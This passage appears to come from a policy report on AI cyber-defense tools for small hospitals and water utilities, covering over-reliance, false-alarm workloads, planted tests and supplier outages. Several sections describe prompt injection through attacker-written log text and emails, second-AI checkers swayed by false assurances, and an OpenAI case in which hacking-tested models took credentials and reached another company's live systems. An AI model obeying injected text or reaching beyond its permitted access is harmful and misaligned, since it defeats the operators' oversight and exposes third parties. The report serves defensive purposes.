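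All 38 may have been right, since most alerts are harmless. The records do not show which mistakes the analysts overlooked, but the pattern matches Bono's phishing trial, in which people who saw a false "harmless" verdict missed the attack far more often than people without AI. Banstola and colleagues find the analysts' edits reassuring, as a sign that the analysts did not trust the assistant too much. They add that the assistant was not an official tool and analysts used it at their own risk, which would make them careful. Use still grew quickly. The analysts ran about 48% of the team's alerts through the assistant in the last four weeks, and by the end one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

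### Losing the skill to check

People also lose skills they leave to a machine. Bainbridge described experienced plant operators who could bring a process smoothly to a new setting by hand, while beginners overshot and had to correct themselves. An expert who spends years only monitoring becomes a beginner again, and has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. She worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would never acquire. She thought classroom teaching could not replace those skills, because people remember such knowledge only if they use it and see the results.

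Recent evidence from medicine supports this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumors without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. Because the study compared results over time, other changes may explain the drop, and the report calls for more studies. Still, three months is a short time for specialists to lose a noticeable part of a skill they use at work.

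The hospital's IT staff now see every email that employees report. If an agent closed the harmless ones, staff would mostly see emails it had judged malicious, and they would gradually get worse at recognizing ordinary mail from a lab or an insurer, which they need to do to catch the agent's mistakes. Nobody at the water utility reads the logs, so its staff have no such skill to lose, but a tool that handled everything would also keep them from learning.

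Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impossible. The hospital's staff could similarly sort the reported emails without the agent one day a week. At 100 reported emails a week, that is about 20 emails, or 45 minutes of work at the speed of the analysts in Bono's trial. Bainbridge also noted that the automated systems that rarely need a person may require the most training. A manager will find that training hard to justify for a tool that seems to work.

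### A week of alerts

To see how much checking a small staff could do, suppose the hospital connects more of its systems to an AI defense tool, which then receives 1,400 alerts a week. One alert in 1,000 comes from a real attack. The tool flags 95% of the real alerts and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Per week |
|---|---|
| Real alerts | 1.4 |
| Real alerts that the tool flags (95%) | 1.33 |
| Harmless alerts that the tool flags (2%) | 28 |
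| Alerts for the staff to read | about 29 |
| Real alerts that the tool closes | 0.07 |

The staff need about 7 hours a week to read the 29 alerts at 15 minutes each. Reading all 1,400 would take 350 hours a week, the work of nearly nine full-time employees. Without the tool, the staff could use the same 7 hours to read 29 alerts picked at random, and they would come across a real one about every eight months. With the tool, they see one or two a week. This is a strong argument for adoption, even if the tool is much worse than assumed.

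Only 4.5% of the alerts the tool flags are real, so the staff would investigate 21 false alarms for each real alert. This happens because real attacks are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless alerts produces far more false alarms than true ones.

The workload depends almost entirely on the share of harmless alerts that the tool flags. If that share were 0.2%, the staff would read about four alerts a week, a third of them real. At 10%, they would spend 35 hours a week reading alerts. The agent in *SIR-Bench* failed to reject more than a quarter of false alarms. At that rate, the three IT staff would spend about 93 hours a week reading alerts, more than three-quarters of their working time.

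False alarms also wear people down. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarizes research in which they are a common reason people stop using an automated aid. Even diligent readers make mistakes. The analysts in Bono's trial rejected 12% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts. At that rate, the hospital's staff would dismiss about eight real alerts a year, while the tool itself would miss only 3.6 attacks. Cutting false alarms might therefore do more to help the hospital catch attacks than raising the tool's 95% detection rate.

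These figures count each real alert as a separate attack. One attack usually sets off several alerts, so the hospital would completely miss fewer than 3.6 attacks a year, unless the tool makes the same mistake on every alert from an attack.

### Why spot checks find so little

A small staff would rarely catch a missed attack by reading a sample of the alerts that the tool closes. In this example, the tool closes about 1,371 alerts a week, of which an average of 0.07 are real attacks, or about 1 in 20,000. If the hospital's staff spent three hours a week reviewing 12 of them, they would review 624 a year and find a missed attack about once every 31 years. Finding one a year would take 94 hours of reading a week.

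A year of spot checks that finds no mistakes is only weak evidence that the tool is good. The table assumes that the reviewer recognizes every real attack in the sample.

| Share of real alerts the tool flags | Real alerts missed per year | Time for spot checks to find one | Chance that a year of checks finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.6 | 31 years | 97% |
| 50% | 36 | 3 years | 73% |
| 0% | 73 | 19 months | 53% |

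Even if the tool missed every attack, a year of weekly reviews would have a slightly better than even chance of finding none of them. Reviewers also don't recognize every attack, especially when they know the tool has already classified the alert as harmless. If they overlooked half of the attacks they were shown, the 31 years would become 62.

The rarity of mistakes helps explain why people stop checking. The hospital's staff would have to read alerts for about 4,900 hours to find one mistake, so an employee who gives up after a few weeks is right that checking rarely finds one. The usual experiments are also a poor guide to checking in practice, because the researchers had to include enough errors to study.

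| Who reviewed the AI's output | Share of the output that was wrong |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (Beck and colleagues) | 4 of 7 |
| Participants in the *ContextBuddy* study | 2 of 4 |
| Security analysts (Bono) | 2 of 25 |
| Hospital staff reading closed alerts (the example) | 1 in 20,000 |

*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested people on sets of four network alerts, two of which the AI had classified wrongly. Twelve of the 13 participants had never used an intrusion detection system. They resemble the staff of a small utility, which makes the study unusually relevant, but utility staff will see errors much less often. Participants missed a third or half of the mistakes when half of the AI's answers were wrong, and they would presumably miss more if errors were years apart.

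Reviewers can catch more mistakes by checking the alerts that the tool is more likely to have gotten wrong. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, the agents made many of their errors after searching the logs and finding nothing, so a reviewer could start with the alerts that the tool closed for lack of evidence. Spot checks also work much better against a mistake that repeats. If a new tool wrongly closes every alert about the hospital's remote logins, a person reading a dozen alerts of that type may notice within a week. The pattern would be harder to notice in a sample spread evenly over all the alerts.

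### What planted tests can prove

Staff can plant a test, such as a login from an unusual country with a test account, instead of waiting to find a rare event by luck. Every test gives a usable result because the reviewers already know the right answer.

A few successes still prove little. Suppose the tool catches 20 planted attacks out of 20. A tool that misses 14% of attacks would do the same about 5% of the time, since 0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 0.05. So 20 successes out of 20 rule out a miss rate above 14% with 95% confidence, but nothing lower. For any number of tests *n* without a miss, the highest miss rate still possible is

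*1 − 0.05^(1/n).*

| Planted tests, all caught | Miss rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A 14% miss rate in the hospital example would mean about ten missed alerts a year instead of 3.6. To show that the tool misses no more than 5%, the hospital would need 59 tests without a failure. Even a tool that catches 95% would probably fail at least one of them. At one test a month, the tests would take nearly five years, and the vendor will have changed the software several times by then.

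Planted tests are much better at exposing a bad tool than at certifying a good one. A tool that misses half of all attacks has only a 3% chance of catching five out of five planted attacks. A single test can also reveal that the tool cannot see part of the network. If a contractor connects to a spare pump controller through the plant's cellular modem and the tool raises no alert, the water utility has learned more about what the tool misses than it would from years of reading closed alerts.

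These numbers apply only if the test attacks resemble real ones. A tool that catches an easy phishing email may still miss a harder one. Whoever runs the tests will also tend to repeat the few they know how to run, and 59 versions of the same test provide little evidence of how the tool handles other kinds of attack.

The same tests can show whether staff are paying attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", which organizations could use to monitor whether employees depend too much on AI. One version would deliberately show staff a wrong verdict. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep people alert, because they then stop trusting it. A simulated attack avoids this problem because the tool works normally and staff see one more true alarm. In the hospital example, one planted attack a week that the tool flags would raise the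 share of flagged alerts worth acting on from 4.5% to nearly 8%. That might make the other alerts seem more worth reading.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

One remedy from research on decision-making is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Liu and Gao cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance. The hospital's staff would write down whether an email or a login record looked like an attack, and only then see the tool's verdict.

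The method is slower, and it removes some of the reason for having the tool. Bainbridge cited a study in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer was extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says people often delegate to AI for convenience, so rules that make them work without it go against their incentives. The hospital could not apply the method to every alert, since that would bring back the 350 hours.

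Applying it only to flagged alerts has a flaw too, because staff would know that the tool considered every alert in their queue suspicious. Mixing the 12 weekly spot checks into the same queue, unmarked, would remove that clue without adding reading time. It would also keep staff from skimming the closed alerts, as people do when they know something has already been cleared.

At the water utility, the method works only for questions that the night operator can answer. Asking whether a login looks malicious is pointless. A better form would ask whether anyone from the pump supplier is working on the system tonight, and show the tool's verdict after the operator has answered. Answering requires no knowledge of computers and gives the contractor a fact that the tool does not have.

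Explanations are a less reliable remedy. Liu and Gao cite some studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the whole task alone. This fits the university field study, where analysts took to the assistant once it showed screenshots of its sources. A fluent paragraph makes a claim sound plausible without helping analysts check it.

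### Better confidence displays

A tool can also attach a confidence score to each verdict, to show staff where to look harder. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated the effect on a public collection of network records that includes known attacks. In one version, the simulated analyst saw uncorrected scores, which often misstate the real chance of an attack, and passed on only alerts that scored at least 70%. In another, software first adjusted the scores to match how often such alerts turned out to be real. It then recommended passing on any alert whose chance of being real was at least

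*cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).*

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, this threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The adjusted version missed far fewer attacks. Much of that result follows from the assumptions, because an analyst who ignores everything below 70% is bound to miss more than one who acts on anything above 9%. The simulation involved no people, so it cannot show how real staff would read the scores.

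The formula still shows what a small operator is up against. If a missed attack costs the hospital 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, which is hardly extreme, the threshold falls to 0.1%. That is also the share of the hospital's alerts that are real, so the rule would send staff every alert the tool rated at least as likely as average to be real, far more than they could read. Unlike a large organization, which can hire enough people to use the formula's threshold, the hospital has to set its threshold by the hours its staff can spare and accept more missed attacks.

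### Using a second AI as the checker

Since people cannot reread 1,371 closed alerts a week, the hospital could have a second AI do it. Whether the second AI would catch the first one's errors depends on how it treats the first one's conclusions. Liu and Gao tested something similar. They gave language models pairs of code snippets, one with a known security flaw and the other with the flaw fixed, and asked whether each snippet was vulnerable. The code came with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, and others were false claims that a safety check was present or that one was missing. The experiments covered 916 pairs and eleven model configurations from four vendors.

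The false assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The false warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. True notes barely helped. The people in Bono's trial and the university study also seem to have checked warnings but accepted assurances. Closing an alert as harmless is an assurance too, so a second AI that sees the tool's verdict and reasons may well agree without checking the alert itself.

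Telling the models to be skeptical did not reliably help. The best instruction worked on the first set of code but failed on a new one. In a small preliminary test, the model judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly without notes but only five or six when given the notes as a checklist, because it tended to call the code safe once it had worked through the items.

Liu and Gao had more success when they made the model check each of the tool's claims in a separate step and then showed it which claims had failed. On 300 new pairs, one model's accuracy rose by 12 points when the tool's notes gave false assurances, and it did not fall when the notes were true. Another model's gain was about half as large and could be due to chance. These tests used code, not security alerts. Tsegai and colleagues did test alerts, and they also built their best agent around a checker that could not see the reasoning behind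 the first verdict.

Suppose the hospital adds a second AI that rereads every closed alert without seeing the first tool's decision. If it catches 80% of the real alerts that the first tool closed and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, missed alerts fall from 3.6 to about 0.7 a year. The staff also receive another 27 false alarms a week, which doubles their weekly reading to 14 hours. At the 11 cents per alert that Tsegai and colleagues measured, the second AI would cost about $7,800 a year.

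The 80% figure assumes that the two tools make different mistakes. Both would miss an attack that left no trace in the logs they both read, and two products built on the same language model will probably share other errors. The hospital could plant test attacks to measure how often the second AI catches what the first one misses, but if the first catches 95% of attacks, it would probably miss none in a year of monthly tests.

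## What new ways to fail do the tools bring?

A tool that misses an attack leaves the operator roughly where it would have been without the tool. But tools can also cause new harm, for instance by disconnecting a healthy machine or giving an attacker a way in. Most of these dangers existed in security software long before language models, and they have harmed real organizations. With language models, an attacker can also mislead the tool with words, as researchers have shown in tests. A tool may also depend on a model that the model's maker or a government can withdraw, as happened in June 2026.

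### Cutting off something that works

A tool can do harm by containing the wrong thing. In April 2025, Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, locked people out of their accounts at many organizations. A newly added feature that looks for leaked passwords had wrongly marked legitimate users as high risk, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*. Microsoft blamed an internal error in how it logged tokens, the digital passes that keep a user signed in.

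Many administrators suspected a false alarm because the locked accounts had unique passwords. But TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reported that Microsoft was giving them different explanations. Administrators at different organizations could at least compare notes online. The water utility's contractor would first have to hear about the problem. The contractor might also hold the only administrator account, and if the service locked it, nobody could unlock the others. A spare administrator account that the tool cannot disable, with its password in a safe, would mostly solve this.

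Security software has also stopped a medical device. In February 2016, a monitoring computer's screen went black during a heart procedure because antivirus software was running its hourly scan. Healthcare Dive reported that doctors lost about five minutes restarting the computer while the patient lay sedated, then finished the procedure successfully. According to HIPAA Journal, whoever set up the antivirus had told it to scan every file, including patient data and medical images, against the device maker's advice. This was an ordinary installation mistake. The antivirus did not use a language model and had not judged the device to be dangerous. Such a mistake is easy to make when one overworked person installs the same product with the same settings on office computers and medical equipment.

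There seems to be no public case of an AI tool cutting off a pump controller by mistake. Few tools have permission to do so, and a small utility might never identify the cause. The effects would depend on the plant, but they would often resemble those of the July 2026 attacks, with the pumps still running but the staff unable to monitor or control them. But where a well pump relies on level reports from a tank across town, a tool that blocks those reports may cause the tank to run dry, or to overflow if the pump was already running.

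An attacker who knows that a tool isolates machines automatically could also try to trigger it. The safest limit is to let the tool act alone only where a mistake would do little harm. Wrongly isolating an office laptop loses somebody an hour's work, so the hospital could reasonably allow it at 2 a.m., but isolating a controller or an infusion pump needs a person's approval.

### Text that misleads the tool

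A language model receives its instructions and the material it examines as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can put text in front of the model can therefore try to steer it, a technique called prompt injection. Security tools are unusually exposed to it because attackers write much of what the tools read. Attackers write phishing emails, and they can also put text into logs, which record the web addresses that visitors request and the usernames they try.

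*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested a language model that analyzed logs containing text chosen by an attacker. Blunt commands to the model did not work, but subtler text sometimes did. The model's summaries were substantially easier to distort than its verdicts or recommended actions. This is a problem for small operators, who will rely on the summary most. A professional analyst can read the original log entries, but a small utility's contractor will probably read one paragraph and move on to the next client. An all-clear summary would give the contractor even less reason to check the log.

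Other tests suggest the weakness is common. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested attempts to manipulate agents built on twelve models, and only a small subset resisted well. Larger models had some advantage, but size alone did not make a model secure. An agent's ability to recognize an attack also did not reliably predict whether it avoided harm, so a tool may still be influenced by text it flags as suspicious.

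Tools that check software for flaws have a similar problem. Misleading comments in the code can sway their conclusions, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research on security agents. The survey describes tests in which existing defenses made such attacks succeed less often but still left a trade-off between security and usefulness. That trade-off is particularly awkward for security tools, because a filter that removes suspicious text would remove much of what they are meant to read.

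None of these works describes a real operator that attackers harmed in this way. But such a case would be hard to notice, because the only visible result might be one closed alert among hundreds.

Limiting what the model's output can do helps with part of the problem. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes a design in which a defense agent investigates and then fills in a structured report. A separate file, which the agent cannot override, lists what the report may request. The system rejects any request that is malformed or that the logs do not support, and records the reason. An attacker who misled the agent would find it hard to make the system disconnect a healthy machine. However, these checks would not stop an attacker from persuading the agent that a break-in was harmless, because the agent needs no permission to do nothing. An operator therefore also needs a few fixed rules that always alert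 a person, whatever the model concludes. The water utility could have one for any new program that connects to a pump controller.

### An attacker who takes over the tool

A defense tool needs accounts that can read nearly everything on the network it protects, and it often needs permission to run commands on every computer. An attacker who takes over the tool gets the same access. This risk is older than AI, and criminals exploited it on a large scale in July 2021.

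The software was Kaseya's VSA, which managed service providers, the outside firms that run IT for small organizations, use to control their clients' computers remotely. The attackers used a flaw in copies of VSA that ran on the providers' own servers and spread ransomware from there to the clients (CISA, *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*). Kaseya (2021) said that the attackers had breached only about 50 of its more than 35,000 customers. But many of its customers were service providers, and Kaseya put the number of small businesses hit at 800 to 1,500, or about 16 to 30 for every customer breached. These figures come from a company statement three days after the attack that also stressed how limited the damage was.

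Two of the victims were small towns in Maryland. Leonardtown has about 2,900 residents and North Beach about 2,000, and neither had IT staff or a contract with Kaseya, according to StateScoop's *Maryland towns impacted in Kaseya ransomware breach*. The attack locked Leonardtown's staff out of their files, delayed the quarterly utility bills and took down the online payment site. The town's service provider told it that the attackers had not hacked the provider's servers or the town's network directly, but had come through "the remote monitoring and security software we utilize", according to The Hill's *Maryland town knocked offline as part of massive ransomware attack*.

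North Beach fared better. The attack did not affect its water system, telephones or backup server, and staff kept working with programs and files stored online, according to statements published by the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2021). The town did not explain why the water system was unaffected, but the most likely reason is that VSA was not installed on it.

CISA's *Guidance for MSPs and Small- and Mid-sized Businesses* (2021), published soon after the attack, notes that service providers are valuable targets because one break-in reaches many clients. The problem persists in the water sector. *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks* (Starks, 2026) reports that Tom Dobbins, who runs WaterISAC, counts insecure connections through integrators, the outside firms that install and maintain control systems, among the sector's biggest weaknesses. An AI defense tool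 adds another outside connection, and a small utility may not have a list of its existing ones.

A defense agent also chooses how to use its access. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had obtained passwords or similar credentials and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) rejects the popular description of the models as "gone rogue", because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards and told them to find paths through a computer system, and nobody had reliably enforced any boundary.

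The episode shows that something other than the model has to enforce a boundary, although it does not show how often a defense agent would overstep, because those models were attacking on instruction. An account that cannot reach the pumps protects them better than a written instruction to leave them alone. A tool that can only read logs could still leak information if an attacker took it over, but it could not encrypt the billing records. That is a good reason to start with read-only access, although the operator then has no automatic containment at night.

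### What outsiders can learn from a plant's data

A tool that monitors a plant's equipment also collects a detailed record of how the plant runs. *Rough Water Ahead*, a pump industry article by Danahy, who works for a security company, presents this as a problem with tools that utilities themselves buy. Danahy writes that in June 2026 the EPA and WaterISAC documented cases in which AI providers asked for complete operating logs.

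On June 4, WaterISAC's *Safeguarding Sensitive Operational Information* (2026) reported that AI service providers had filed several public records requests, which let anyone ask a government body for its documents. One request sought a utility's complete 2026 logs from its SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software that collects readings from a plant and lets staff control it. The requested logs ran from water treatment through to wastewater and included water flows, tank levels and daily pump hours. The requester seemed to know which database the utility used to store its readings. The original notices do not mention purchases.

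WaterISAC was concerned that records from many utilities, combined, could reveal patterns and weaknesses that a single utility's records would not. It did not know why the companies wanted the data, and nothing in its notice suggests that they were planning an attack. The EPA agreed with the concern and encouraged utilities to judge how sensitive a request is before deciding, within their state's disclosure laws, whether to answer it. Small public utilities are more exposed to this risk than private companies because they must respond to such requests and may have no lawyer who knows the exemptions.

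The notices still matter to a utility buying a tool, because a vendor that monitors hundreds of plants holds the same kind of combined record, with the utilities' consent. In guidance summarized by WaterISAC, CISA and its partners ask operators to consider the vendor's role and the security of their data before they bring AI into OT. Many have not begun to do this. Danahy cites an AWWA survey in which 49% of utilities had no active policy on AI use, and the respondents came mostly from larger systems. The main limits on this risk are ordinary contract terms, such as how long the vendor keeps the data, who else can see it, and whether the vendor may use it to train models.

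### One supplier failing for everyone

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its Falcon security software to millions of Windows computers at once. A programming error made the computers crash and restart. CrowdStrike soon had a fix, but someone had to apply it by hand at each affected machine, because a computer that keeps crashing cannot receive it over the internet.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on US hospitals. The researchers had already been scanning hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to spot ransomware attacks, so they could see which services stopped responding that day. Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had a detectable disruption. The researchers looked up what 1,098 of the failed services did and judged that 239 directly affected patients, including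 access to patients' scans, fetal monitoring, and portals where staff read health records.

The update clearly caused most of the 128 outages recorded for one type of hospital service on July 19, since there had been about six a day in the two weeks before.

The study covers hospitals that use Epic, a records system most common in large health systems, and it has no data on what happened to patients. It also probably understates how long recovery took, because the scans showed when a hospital's online services returned but not whether somebody had repaired the computer at each nurses' station. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) described a "massive and non-stop" effort by hospital staff to restore their systems.

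No one seems to have measured recovery at small organizations in the same way. The available accounts suggest it took days rather than hours after both the CrowdStrike outage and the Kaseya attack.

| Who | What went wrong | When systems came back |
|---|---|---|
| 553 US hospitals timed by address scans (Tully and colleagues) | CrowdStrike update | 58% within 6 hours, 8% after more than 2 days |
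| English general practices (Pulse) | CrowdStrike update, through their records supplier | Over the weekend, with a backlog the next week |
| Leonardtown (StateScoop) | Kaseya attack | About a week |
| North Beach (Southern Maryland Chronicle) | Kaseya attack | 10 days |

The English practices are the family doctors' offices of the National Health Service, and many are small businesses. Most of them use a records system called EMIS, which stopped working that Friday. The Independent's *GPs and pharmacies hit by global IT outage* reported that around 3,700 practices were affected. Staff went back to pen and paper, and Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported that they faced a considerable backlog the following week. Even a practice that did not use CrowdStrike could have lost access to its records that day. An operator can therefore depend on a security product without knowing its name,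 as the two Maryland towns had depended on Kaseya.

A small organization may also have to wait for repairs. The rural hospital might have 200 computers. At 15 minutes each, repairing them would take 50 hours, or about 17 hours for each of the three IT staff. The water utility's eight computers would take only two hours, but its contractor probably installed the same tool for every client. With 30 clients of that size, the contractor would have 60 hours of repairs, plus driving, and the last client would wait well over a week. One small business owner told Fortune (2024) of having no one else to depend on.

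A supplier can also stop a service on purpose. When Kaseya learned of the attack, it shut down the version of VSA it hosted, although it had no evidence that anyone had broken into it. It began restoring service on July 11, according to CISA. For nine days, providers that had escaped the attack could not use the software to look after their clients.

In November 2026, one outage cut off millions of users of Microsoft 365 email and another made US aviation authorities halt departures. Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, said in *Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks May Be Fueling Outages* (Alspach, 2026) that some of the recent outages probably came from organizations hurrying to patch and harden their systems against AI attacks. Former security officials gave a similar warning in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta,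 2026). This is plausible, since hurried changes are more likely to break something, but it is a judgment rather than a finding about any particular outage.

Paganini (2026) reported in *The Microsoft Outage Left 15 Hotel Guests Poisoned by Chlorine* that the outage stopped a German hotel's chlorine alarm from emailing its warnings, and 15 guests were poisoned. Water plants use chlorine too. If a utility's defense tool and process alarms all send warnings through the same email account, one outage silences them all. A siren or an automatic phone call is an inexpensive backup.

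Operators have a harder choice about updates. If the hospital ran each new version on a few office computers for a day before installing it everywhere, a fault like CrowdStrike's would stop a few machines instead of 200. But security updates often help the software recognize a new attack, so the other computers would go a day without that protection. For machines that patients or pumps depend on, the delay is probably worth it, if the product allows it. Many small operators will have whatever setting the vendor chose.

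### Losing the tool

A utility can plan for the end of a free program because the date is known, although the same person has to do the planning. There seems to be no published account of a small operator that lost an AI defense tool because a grant ran out or the price went up. Most of the programs are too new for that to have happened.

Users have already lost access to AI models without notice. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. International access to the more widely used model returned on July 1, with tighter safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski, who describe the shutdown, note that some businesses had built the models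 into their daily work and had to stop in the middle of a task. They add that ordinary plans for supplier failure had not allowed for this, because the supplier was working normally and could do nothing about the order.

They do not name a defense tool that stopped working. A vendor that depended on one of those models would probably have switched to another within hours or days, and its customers might never have known. That could be worse than an obvious failure, because the tool could become much worse at its job while the hospital's staff saw the same screen and the same kind of summaries. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, changing the model was enough to turn a good agent into one that missed most attack alerts. A planted test after any change of model could reveal this, provided the vendor tells its customers about the change.

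Woodward and Rogoyski also think supply is uncertain because the AI companies spend far more than they earn. They expect a failing company would find a buyer, after which prices and the pace of improvement might change. They suggest that countries worried about losing access keep in reserve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A town utility could not manage that, but its vendor could, and the utility can ask before buying whether the product would keep working if its main model became unavailable.

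Losing the tool does the most damage if the operator has given up other protection to adopt it. A utility in a six-month pilot might let its old security subscription lapse to save $3,000, then have neither product in month seven. It would also lose any records kept only in the vendor's system, such as its device list and which alerts were harmless. Keeping the old product until the pilot ends and saving a copy of the device list every month would prevent most of this at little cost.

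### Protections that lapse

An operator may also neglect other protections because the tool seems to make them unnecessary. This risk has little to do with AI. Nobody seems to have documented it at a small operator that installed an AI defense tool, and it would be hard to prove because most small operators had few protections to begin with.

The CrowdStrike outage showed how a fallback can decay when it is rarely used. *Cybersecurity and all that…* (Delaney, 2024), a London doctor's account of that Friday, describes office staff searching frantically for the paper forms they use when the computers are down. Delaney could not remember when they had last needed the forms, and attributed the neglect to a usually reliable system and a degree of complacency. The practice found the forms and began seeing patients only half an hour late. A water plant that had not opened its valves by hand for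 five years might take longer to switch to manual operation, because it would first have to find out which valves had seized.

The basic protections are the most important ones for an operator to keep. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-assisted attacks seen so far used familiar weaknesses, including outdated software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. An AI defense tool may detect someone using such a weakness, but the weakness remains until a person fixes it.

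At the water utility, reviewing the tool's alerts takes time away from basic security work. Suppose the contractor spends five hours a month on updates, passwords and checking which equipment faces the internet. If the tool sends 12 alerts a month that take 15 minutes each, only two hours are left for that work. The trade could still be worthwhile, but not in a month when a pump controller is reachable from the internet. The contractor should take the controller off the internet before reviewing any alerts.

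Operators may also be tempted to do without an outside investigator after an attack, since a language-model tool can write a convincing report. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on eleven language models on 370 cases built from 56 reconstructed attacks, which imitated skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time. On average, the agents found enough evidence of 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the logs could reveal, and their reports cited enough evidence of only 25.0%.

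A hospital that cleaned up according to such a report could miss an account the attackers had created to get back in. Everything in the report might be accurate, so reading it carefully would not reveal the gap. Wang and colleagues also varied which logs the agents had and how far back they went, because an agent that succeeds with full records may fail with sparse ones, which small operators often have. Keeping more logs for longer is fairly cheap and helps both the tool and any human investigator.

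Rehearsal is the best way to check whether the other protections still work. Danahy recommends the free EPA and CISA exercises for water systems, in which staff talk through an emergency step by step, and suggests a scenario where the controls are locked and staff must run the plant manually at peak demand. A small utility could add that its defense tool is down and its contractor is busy with 29 other clients.

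## Who should run the tool: the operator, a vendor or a shared center?

An operator can run an AI defense tool itself, pay a managed detection and response (MDR) firm to run it, or join a center that a government or nonprofit runs for many operators at once. Most small operators would give up little independence by choosing an outsider. The hypothetical water utility already depends on a contractor with 29 other clients, so it is mostly choosing which outsider to rely on and what that outsider may do without asking.

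### What it costs to have someone awake

Ransomware gangs often strike at night or on weekends, when offices are empty. Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people on 40-hour schedules, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. If each costs $100,000 a year, the water utility would spend $500,000 a year, or $83 for each of its 6,000 customers. A firm that spreads the same five people over 500 clients spends $1,000 a year per client. An AI tool lets those five people cover more clients, but someone still has to be on duty at all hours for the cases it can't settle.

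MDR firms often charge by the computer. At a hypothetical $15 per computer per month, the rural hospital would pay $36,000 a year for its 200 computers. The water utility would pay only $1,440 for its eight, too little to interest most firms, so it would probably face a much higher minimum fee.

Some products for small sites are cheap. AlphaGuardian, which sells security equipment to rural water systems, advertises a subscription starting at $99 a month for very small sites. That price covers updates and maintenance for its monitoring device, and the company sells incident response separately. A utility that looked only at the monthly price could end up with a device that detects attacks and nobody to respond to them.

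| | Operator runs it | MDR firm runs it | Shared center runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the water utility | A license ($12,000 in the earlier example) and about $6,000 of the contractor's time | A fee, often with a minimum, and some of the contractor's time | Little or nothing while funding lasts, and some of the contractor's time |
| Who watches at night | Nobody, or the tool alone | The firm's analysts | The center's analysts, or a firm it pays |
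| Who answers for a mistake | The operator | The operator, with limited compensation from the firm | The operator, probably with no compensation |
| Who can run planted tests | The operator, if someone there knows how | The operator or an outside tester | The center, across all its members |
| Knowledge of the plant | Good | Poor at first | Poor, unless the center sends people to visit |

### What outsiders do better

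An outside firm should supervise the tool better than the operator's own staff, because its analysts don't also have to do jobs like repairing scanners. This advantage shrinks if the firm gives each analyst too many clients, and a small customer rarely knows how many clients its analyst has.

An outside firm knows much less about the plant than the plant's own staff do. When somebody connects to a pump controller at 2 a.m., the firm's analyst cannot tell whether it is the pump supplier doing repairs. The analyst can phone the night operator to find out, if the firm has the plant's number and the operator knows such calls are genuine.

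Installation requires knowledge of both the software and the site. A firm that has set up the same software 300 times will make fewer mistakes with its settings than a contractor doing it for the first time. But the firm will probably work remotely, and a remote engineer is unlikely to find an undocumented modem in a pump house unless someone on site opens the cabinet and looks.

Sharing helps operators most in learning how far to trust the tool. Testing alone once a month, the hospital would need almost 25 years to run the 299 planted tests that could show a miss rate below 1%. A center with 100 members, each testing once a month, could run that many in three months. A firm with 500 clients would also see about 50 real attacks a year if each client suffered one serious attack every ten years.

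These pooled results show how the tool performs where it has good data, but not whether it can detect a particular utility's modem, so each site still needs at least one test of its own. The firm should not be the only one choosing the tests, since it has a commercial reason to prefer those it will pass. A utility can ask an independent tester to stage an attack without warning the firm's analysts, if the contract allows it.

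Neither a vendor nor a shared center can provide the manual fallback. An analyst in another state cannot open a valve by hand, and the attack may also cut the plant's internet connection.

#### Who is liable

An operator remains responsible for its service even if a vendor or shared center runs the tool. A water utility still has to supply safe water, and a hospital still owes its patients proper care. Under US health privacy law, a firm that handles patient data for a hospital has its own duties, but the hospital keeps its duties too.

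MDR contracts commonly cap what the firm will pay, often at about a year's fees, and exclude indirect losses such as canceled appointments. If the hospital paid $36,000 a year and a missed attack cost it $1.5 million, such a cap would cover about 2% of the loss. If the service were free, the same cap would cover nothing. The hospital would have even less recourse against volunteers, because a federal law generally protects unpaid volunteers at nonprofits from lawsuits over ordinary negligence.

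An MDR firm that fears blame for missing an attack will want to isolate computers quickly. If it isolates the wrong one, the plant or the hospital bears most of the harm. The contract should therefore specify who may disconnect which machines.

### The Water Watch Center

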